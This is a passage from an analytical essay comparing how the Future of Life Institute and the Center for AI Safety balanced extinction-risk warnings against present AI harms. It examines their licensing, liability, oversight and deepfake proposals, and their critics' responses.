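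Margaret Mitchell, who had said that ignoring present harms was a privilege, signed this platform alongside Bengio and Russell. Its warnings cover biological weapons and rogue AI systems as well as wrongful arrests, so Mitchell, one of the pause letter's sharpest critics, was evidently willing to endorse a statement on both present harms and future dangers when present harms got most of the space.

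### Licences for which systems?

FLI's next list was much narrower. On 30 May 2023, the day CAIS published the extinction statement, FLI endorsed it and added its own demands. The demands in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI on “A Statement on AI Risk” and Next Steps* (2023) include treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons, an international agency, limits on openly publishing the most powerful models, and, again, a pause. Developers of systems above a certain capability level would need approval before release, as drug companies do.

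Regulators would keep monitoring approved systems for "ethical risks", which could include bias. But face-matching software would fall below the threshold, and the list omits liability, content provenance and incident records, so it would not help the man in the cell. FLI had not withdrawn its April brief, and a text supporting a statement about extinction will naturally be about extinction. Still, most of the measures for present harms dropped out when extinction was the topic, which is a small example of what we would expect if the distraction charge were right.

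By September, FLI's policy requests addressed bias again. Its summary of them, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), called for audits for "risks and biases", though only of powerful systems. A month later, FLI went further in a letter to leading members of Congress, written with Encode Justice, then a movement of nearly 900 young people.

*AI Licensing for a Better Future* (2023), by Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, rejects "the false choice" between documented present harms and possible future catastrophes. It argues that AI governance "is not zero-sum" and, unlike FLI's FAQ, supports this with a proposal. A federal body would license both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Independent evaluators would test for bias, discrimination and manipulation as well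 as for loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. Developers would have to show that an advanced system was "ethical, fair, safe, and reliable" before it could be used.

Police face matching would probably count as a high-risk use, so this plan would also cover the wrongful arrest. It would do less about job losses. The letter lists labour displacement among present harms, but a bias test cannot detect it, and only the general requirement that a system's benefits outweigh its risks might apply. The two organisations also wanted civil society and the public to have more say in AI policy and industry to have less, as the DAIR critics had demanded in March.

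When speakers at a US Senate hearing proposed a licensing system, Sarah Myers West doubted that it would make companies behave better. In comments to The Verge that the AI Now Institute republished, Myers West predicted a "superficial checkbox exercise" in which licensed companies carry on as before and "don't face any real liability" when their systems go wrong. Those comments were not about FLI's plan, which is tougher than box-ticking because outsiders do the testing and the developer has to prove its case. They still point to a weakness, because if an injured person has to prove negligence, a company can produce its licence as evidence that it took care. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so the licence is much less useful. FLI's April brief answers Myers West well because it proposes strict liability for any AI that affects people's rights. The October letter doesn't mention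 liability.

### Strict liability for the giants, a ban for deepfakes

By June 2024 FLI had given up part of that answer. In May a group of senators had published a roadmap for AI legislation, and FLI replied with detailed proposals in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). *Turning Vision into Action* proposed strict liability only for general-purpose systems trained with more than roughly 10^25 arithmetic operations, or equally capable ones. By FLI's count, fewer than ten existing systems would qualify. Above a lower threshold of about 10^23, the law would presume negligence unless the developer could show otherwise. AI built for a single domain would be subject to existing law in that domain.

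This is clearly worse for the man in the cell, because he would no longer be guaranteed strict liability from the developer. He might still benefit from joint and several liability, which FLI wanted for AI systems unless existing law divided responsibility differently.

This resulted from how FLI argued for strict liability. US law imposes it on "abnormally dangerous" activities, meaning uncommon ones that carry a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. To show that advanced AI qualifies, FLI cited a survey in which about half of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. That argument makes a victim's remedy depend on the worst damage the system could do, so software that can only seriously harm one person at a time doesn't qualify.

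By contrast, FLI became much stricter on deepfakes. Its April 2023 brief had not proposed a ban on any use of AI, but it now put deepfakes among the uses that should be "either extremely limited or banned", and it welcomed the senators' proposal to ban social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. FLI cited a 2019 finding that 96% of deepfakes were sexual. It wanted developers, providers and users to face civil or criminal liability, and cloud companies to be required to cut off customers they knew were making harmful deepfakes. It also conceded that labels, which it had favoured since the pause letter, do little for a person who appears in a fake sexual image, because the image causes distress even when everyone knows it is fake.

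### Superintelligence and children

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, FLI's best-known text since the pause letter, contains nothing on present harms. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe. More than 134,000 people have signed it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, a release by FLI's press contact Hardin (2026), quotes the statement and mentions lost jobs and civil liberties, but as consequences of the race to superintelligence. None of the prominent signatories it names wrote the DAIR statement.

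*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is very different because many of its 33 principles concern products already on sale, though one repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence. Hardin (2026) reports in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition* that a coalition of unions, faith groups, campaigners and AI researchers wrote the principles in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. Companies would have to test chatbots before release for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts, and could not use emotional attachment to exploit children. People could have their personal data deleted from training sets. Developers and deployers would be liable for defects, and nobody could avoid legal responsibility by blaming an AI, a principle that could apply to wrongful arrests.

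None of the 33 principles mentions discrimination, the first harm in FLI's 2023 FAQ, or the environment by name. On jobs, the coalition asks for shared prosperity and democratic decisions about AI's role in work. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, seems to have thought this was not enough. It supported "the spirit" of the declaration and added its own statement, in which it asks for stronger bargaining rights and protection of workers' civil rights, and warns of discriminatory outcomes.

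The breadth of the coalition may explain the omission, since Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader are unlikely to both endorse principles that dwell on racial bias. Protecting children is easier to agree on. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 77% of likely US voters agreed that companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment to AI, while 69% supported the ban on superintelligence. FLI could have chosen the topic out of concern for children, or because it wins support for stricter AI regulation in general. We can't tell which from the poll, but the rules would benefit the children they protect either way.

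Some of FLI's former opponents did join. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation and a co-founder of AI Now, endorsed the declaration, as did Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the pause letter, and the legal director of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York group that campaigns against police surveillance. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell were not on the list of endorsers in April 2026. Whittaker's support is the strongest evidence that FLI's later work could win over people from AI ethics, but the declaration covers present harms far more than either of the 2023 letters did.

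FLI also committed money and staff to these issues. It budgeted up to $8 million for Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign in five states. By then its loudest critics came from the opposite side of the debate. Dawn (2026) reported that leading figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accused it of "AI doomerism" that would slow innovation and help China.

In March 2026 Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with FLI on harms from AI companion apps (Hardin, 2026). The agencies were to train crisis counsellors to recognise distress or dependency that chatbots had contributed to, and to create an official form on which parents, teachers or anyone else could report harm. Tegmark appeared with DeSantis and argued for inspection by pointing out that a restaurant in Tallahassee "can't sell even a sandwich" until an inspector has checked the kitchen (WFSU,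 2026).

The form resembles the incident records in FLI's April 2023 brief, and it improves on them by letting victims file reports themselves. But it is meant for companion apps, not police software, and a report brings no compensation. Officials would use the reports to inform future laws, which were slow to arrive. A Florida bill on companion chatbots died in committee on 13 March, four days after the announcement, according to LegiScan's *Companion Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026).

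## How did CAIS and Hendrycks present extinction as one AI risk among many?

FLI could answer its critics by pointing to the recommendations in its letter. The CAIS statement was a single sentence with no recommendations, so CAIS's defence rests on the texts around it: a preamble, a press release, a newsletter and a one-page policy document. It also rests on a policy brief from the AI Now Institute, which Hendrycks signed in April 2023, before anyone had criticised the statement. Several of the other signatories later objected to warnings about extinction.

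### What the preamble concedes

The Center for AI Safety opens the preamble by saying that experts, journalists, policymakers and the public increasingly discuss "a broad spectrum of important and urgent risks from AI", but that people can still find it hard to voice concerns about some of the most severe ones. CAIS meant the statement to overcome that difficulty and to show how many experts shared those concerns.

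CAIS concedes that AI poses other urgent risks, but it does not name them, ask anyone to act on them, or mention that AI has already hurt people. It also ranks the risks by reserving "most severe" for dangers from advanced AI. The concession mainly sets up a complaint that everyone talks about the other risks while extinction is awkward to bring up. Like Tegmark in April, CAIS was making a distraction charge of its own. It had some grounds for this, since its newsletter recalled that the White House press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months earlier, but frequent discussion of harms like biased software doesn't mean that anyone has fixed them.

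In the statement itself, CAIS places extinction alongside pandemics and nuclear war, not alongside other harms from AI, and this was the sentence that people signed and newspapers quoted. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) mentions no other risk in its headline. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted the preamble and remarked that it was more than twice as long as the statement, but its headline also mentions only extinction. CAIS was partly responsible for this emphasis, since the headline of its own press release was about the "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War".

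In *Statement on AI Extinction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Hendrycks openly told the AI safety community that he hoped to bring existential risk "further into the overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. He therefore wanted extinction to get more attention, but that is not evidence that he wanted to draw the attention away from work on present harms.

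### "Yes/and"

CAIS was clearer about present harms in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which calls it "crucial" to address the damage people around the world already feel from AI, then also asks for foresight about more advanced systems. This passage is in the fourth paragraph, after a comparison with the atomic bomb. Hendrycks named "malicious use, misinformation, and disempowerment" as immediate risks but left out discrimination. The only specific actions he asked for concerned the future: guardrails, new institutions, and global cooperation on the scale of the effort to prevent nuclear war.

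On Twitter that day, Hendrycks wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice was not "either/or" but "yes/and". In a remark quoted by Popular Science, he added that it would be "reckless to exclusively prioritize present harms" and equally reckless to ignore them. This makes the same point as FLI's phrase "not mutually exclusive", and it also leaves open how to divide attention between present harms and extinction risk.

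The critics in Noema anticipated this reply. They asked why people shouldn't "simply agree that all of it must be a priority", and answered that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funding follows whatever society calls a priority. They argued that making extinction a "global priority" necessarily takes resources from problems such as privacy, biased decisions and the effects of AI on workers. "Necessarily" is too strong, because budgets can grow, but they are right that "priority" means little if it applies to everything. They objected only to ranking extinction risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and did not want research on existential risk to stop.

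The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) gave a better answer in its newsletter the following week. It listed misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation as risks besides extinction, and argued that "different AI risks share common solutions". If that is true, limited attention matters much less, because a parliament with time for only one AI law can choose one that addresses more than one risk. The newsletter also shows what CAIS was watching for, since its section on policymakers' attention to AI risks reported the British prime minister's response to the statement and a White House research plan that mentioned existential risk, but no progress on bias.

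### Three borrowed policies

CAIS argued for shared solutions in *Existing Policy Proposals Targeting Present and Future Harms*, a one-page document from the day before the newsletter. It claims "considerable overlap" between what AI safety and AI ethics researchers want from regulation, and supports this with three policies written by others. CAIS promised that its own recommendations, on the future effects of AI, would follow soon.

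Two of the policies come from *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (2023), an AI Now brief by Kak, Myers West and colleagues. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which originally placed most duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring and largely exempted the developers of general-purpose AI. Kak and colleagues wanted to end that exemption. They were concerned with present harms, including hate speech against minorities, models that reproduce people's phone numbers and medical documents, and facial recognition that misidentifies suspects.

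Hendrycks signed the brief, as did Timnit Gebru, Alex Hanna, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Hendrix (2023) reported in *Experts Urge EU to Regard General Purpose AI as Serious Risk* that it was published on 13 April, more than six weeks before the extinction statement. CAIS told its readers in an April newsletter that its director had signed. His early signature is the best evidence that he did not invent his interest in shared policies in response to criticism. It is weaker evidence that he cared about present harms for their own sake, because the brief would regulate the same systems that he considered most dangerous.

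| Policy | CAIS's source | Present harm | Future risk | Strength of the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | AI Now's brief | Misinformation, bias | Companies neglect safety | Good for disasters a company could pay for, poor for extinction |
| Scrutiny throughout the product cycle | AI Now's brief | Bias, unpaid use of copyrighted work | Systems pursue the wrong goals; research moves too fast | Fair for testing, weaker for rules on data |
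| Human oversight | Draft EU AI Act | Bias, false information | Nobody stops a hazardous system in time | Poor for systems that people cannot follow |

On liability, CAIS quotes a passage about a loophole in the version of the AI Act that national governments preferred. A developer could avoid its duties by excluding all high-risk uses in the instructions. Suppose a large company does this, and a small firm still uses its model to build a program for screening job applicants. If the program marks down women because of the model's training data, the small firm is responsible, even though it can't inspect or change that data. Kak and colleagues wanted the large company to be held responsible for its part.

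The brief contains no draft liability law, so CAIS overstated its content by citing it as an argument for better "legal liability frameworks". In the newsletter CAIS went further, writing that such liability would range from copyright infringement to the creation of chemical weapons, which the brief never mentions. The policy would still help the rejected applicant, who could claim against a company with money. It would do less about misinformation, because although the law professor whom ChatGPT falsely accused of sexual harassment, a case from CAIS's April newsletter, could sue for defamation, a rumour that slightly misleads a million voters leaves no obvious claimant.

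Liability can reduce some future risks, because a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to test its next model, whatever kind of damage that model might do. The incentive weakens when the potential damage exceeds what the company owns, and it disappears for extinction, after which nobody can sue. To connect liability to extinction, CAIS would need something like Tegmark's argument that lawsuits over smaller disasters can make companies careful before a larger one.

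The second policy is to scrutinise the whole product cycle, not only the finished application. CAIS wrote that rules on training data could reduce bias and stop companies from profiting from copyrighted work without paying for it. Mehtab Khan, who helped write the brief, told Hendrix that legislators worried about a model that imitates musicians without compensation, for example, should look at where the company got its data and under what licence.

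CAIS suggested that data rules "may" help in the future against goal misspecification, in which developers give a system a goal that differs from what they want. The rules could sometimes help. For example, if the people who rate a chatbot's answers prefer flattery, it learns to flatter, and an inspector who studied the ratings might notice. But an inspector checking for racial bias or missing licences is looking for something else, and developers can also get the goal wrong in ways unrelated to data. CAIS also suggested that responsible sourcing would slow down AI research, which it probably would, though as a side effect.

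CAIS missed a stronger link in the same brief. Kak and colleagues wanted regulation to cover model development, testing and evaluation as well as data. A developer that must test a model for hate speech before release could also test whether it helps people make weapons. Kak and colleagues warned that there was no settled standard for such evaluations, which was as much a problem for AI safety as for AI ethics.

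CAIS attributed the third policy, human oversight, to two different sources on consecutive days. The one-pager quotes the draft AI Act on letting a person step in and "override a decision or recommendations" that could cause harm, while the newsletter credits the same words to AI Now. The one-pager is right, because the phrase comes from the European Parliament's amendments to the AI Act and does not appear in AI Now's brief. Members adopted the amendments by 499 votes to 28, according to the Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The vote was on 14 June, so CAIS must have used an earlier draft.

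Even in the amendments, those words are only part of a list of factors for the European Commission to weigh when it adds new uses of AI to the high-risk category. The duty of human oversight is in a different article. As the European Commission's *Article 14* summarises it, people must be able to monitor, interpret and override high-risk systems, and must be aware of the danger of relying on them too much.

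The newsletter's small mistake makes the two camps look closer than they were. A human override operates at the point of use, but Kak and colleagues argued that the risks of general-purpose AI "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer".

Oversight is also the weakest of the three policies. When police arrest an innocent man after a false face match, there is already human oversight, because an officer decided to act on the match. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), says many common assumptions about how people monitor automated decisions are too optimistic, and warns that relying on them can lead to harm. CAIS hoped that people could "detect and disable" hazardous systems. They would have to recognise the danger while they could still switch the system off, but the extinction scenarios that worry CAIS largely involve systems too capable for that.

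The Parliament's amendments contained much stronger measures against present harms than the one CAIS picked. They would have banned live facial recognition in public places and software that predicts crimes by profiling people, and given those affected a right to complain to a national authority. CAIS said its list was not exhaustive.

### Objections that CAIS did not fully answer

AI safety and AI ethics can agree on all three policies. The Noema essay acknowledges such cases, giving the example of keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons, which CAIS had also proposed in April. But the essay also describes cases where the two aims conflict. Limiting the open release of models and datasets might keep a dangerous system from people who would misuse it, but it might also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. The one-pager offers legislators no guidance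 on that choice.

Some of the critics in Popular Science doubted the signatories' motives. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff compared them to people who shout "hold me back!" before a fight and called the warning a bluff, though he accepted that most of them meant well. Hendrycks had described the statement as a "coming out" for industry leaders and said that many people in AI had such worries in private. His account counters the charge of bluffing but makes the signatories' conduct harder to explain, because the company heads among them kept building what they said they feared.

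Dylan Baker of DAIR gave a more specific list in the same article: biased algorithms, exploited labour, stolen data and the resources that AI consumes. CAIS's one-pager covers bias and, through copyright, part of the complaint about data. It doesn't cover labour or the climate. The document by Kak and colleagues that CAIS quoted included data annotation in the product cycle, so CAIS could have raised the treatment of annotators without turning to another source.

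Narayanan and Kapoor object on policy grounds. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, whose typical harms include inequality. They prefer to reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient. None of the three policies in the one-pager is drastic, and both men had signed the brief behind two of them. Their objection applies to whatever else CAIS might ask for, and the extinction statement does not indicate what that would be.

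### Hendrycks's paper and CAIS's later work

Weeks after the statement, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers into four categories: malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organisations, and rogue AI. The paper includes several present harms, but treats them as early or small versions of a catastrophe. Fox News' *Tech experts outline the four ways AI could spiral into worldwide catastrophes* reports that the paper counts misinformation and propaganda as malicious use, along with bioterrorism. According to *Risks from AI Overview Summary*, the paper also warns that governments could use AI for censorship and surveillance, and that control of AI by a few could produce the worst inequality in history.

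Gebru and colleagues had also complained about synthetic media and concentrated power, so the paper addresses part of what they wanted FLI to discuss. But it focuses on harm to whole populations under an oppressive state, and a woman whose job application is rejected by a program does not fit easily into any of its four categories. One reason it gives for concern about persuasive AI is that such AI could stop people from acting together against other risks, including those from AI. That gives someone who cares only about catastrophe a reason to fight misinformation, but the critics had a different reason.

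CAIS's later work has had the same emphasis. Hendrycks put both safety and ethics in the title of his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, though the computer scientist Boaz Barak praised it as the "most comprehensive exposition for the case that AI raises catastrophic risks". When asked in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* what policymakers should prioritise, Hendrycks suggested holding companies to their voluntary commitments, testing models for use in weapons and adding safeguards against malicious use, but did not mention bias.

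TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* reports that Hendrycks also became safety adviser to xAI, which Elon Musk launched in July 2023. In April, the Center for AI Safety had predicted that a new company from Musk would add to the competitive pressure that leads developers to neglect safety. An adviser may be able to reduce that danger from inside the company. But the DAIR critics had asked for AI policy to depend less on people with ties to the companies, and Hendrycks's new role went against that request.

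CAIS showed its priorities most clearly in 2024, when its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to plan against "critical harms", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. It would not have addressed false facial recognition matches or biased hiring software. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because it applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions about people.

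CAIS turned to AI's effect on jobs in 2025, when it and the data company Scale AI published the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how much paid freelance work AI agents can complete to a client's standard. Governments could use the results to prepare for layoffs, but the index itself does not help the freelancers.
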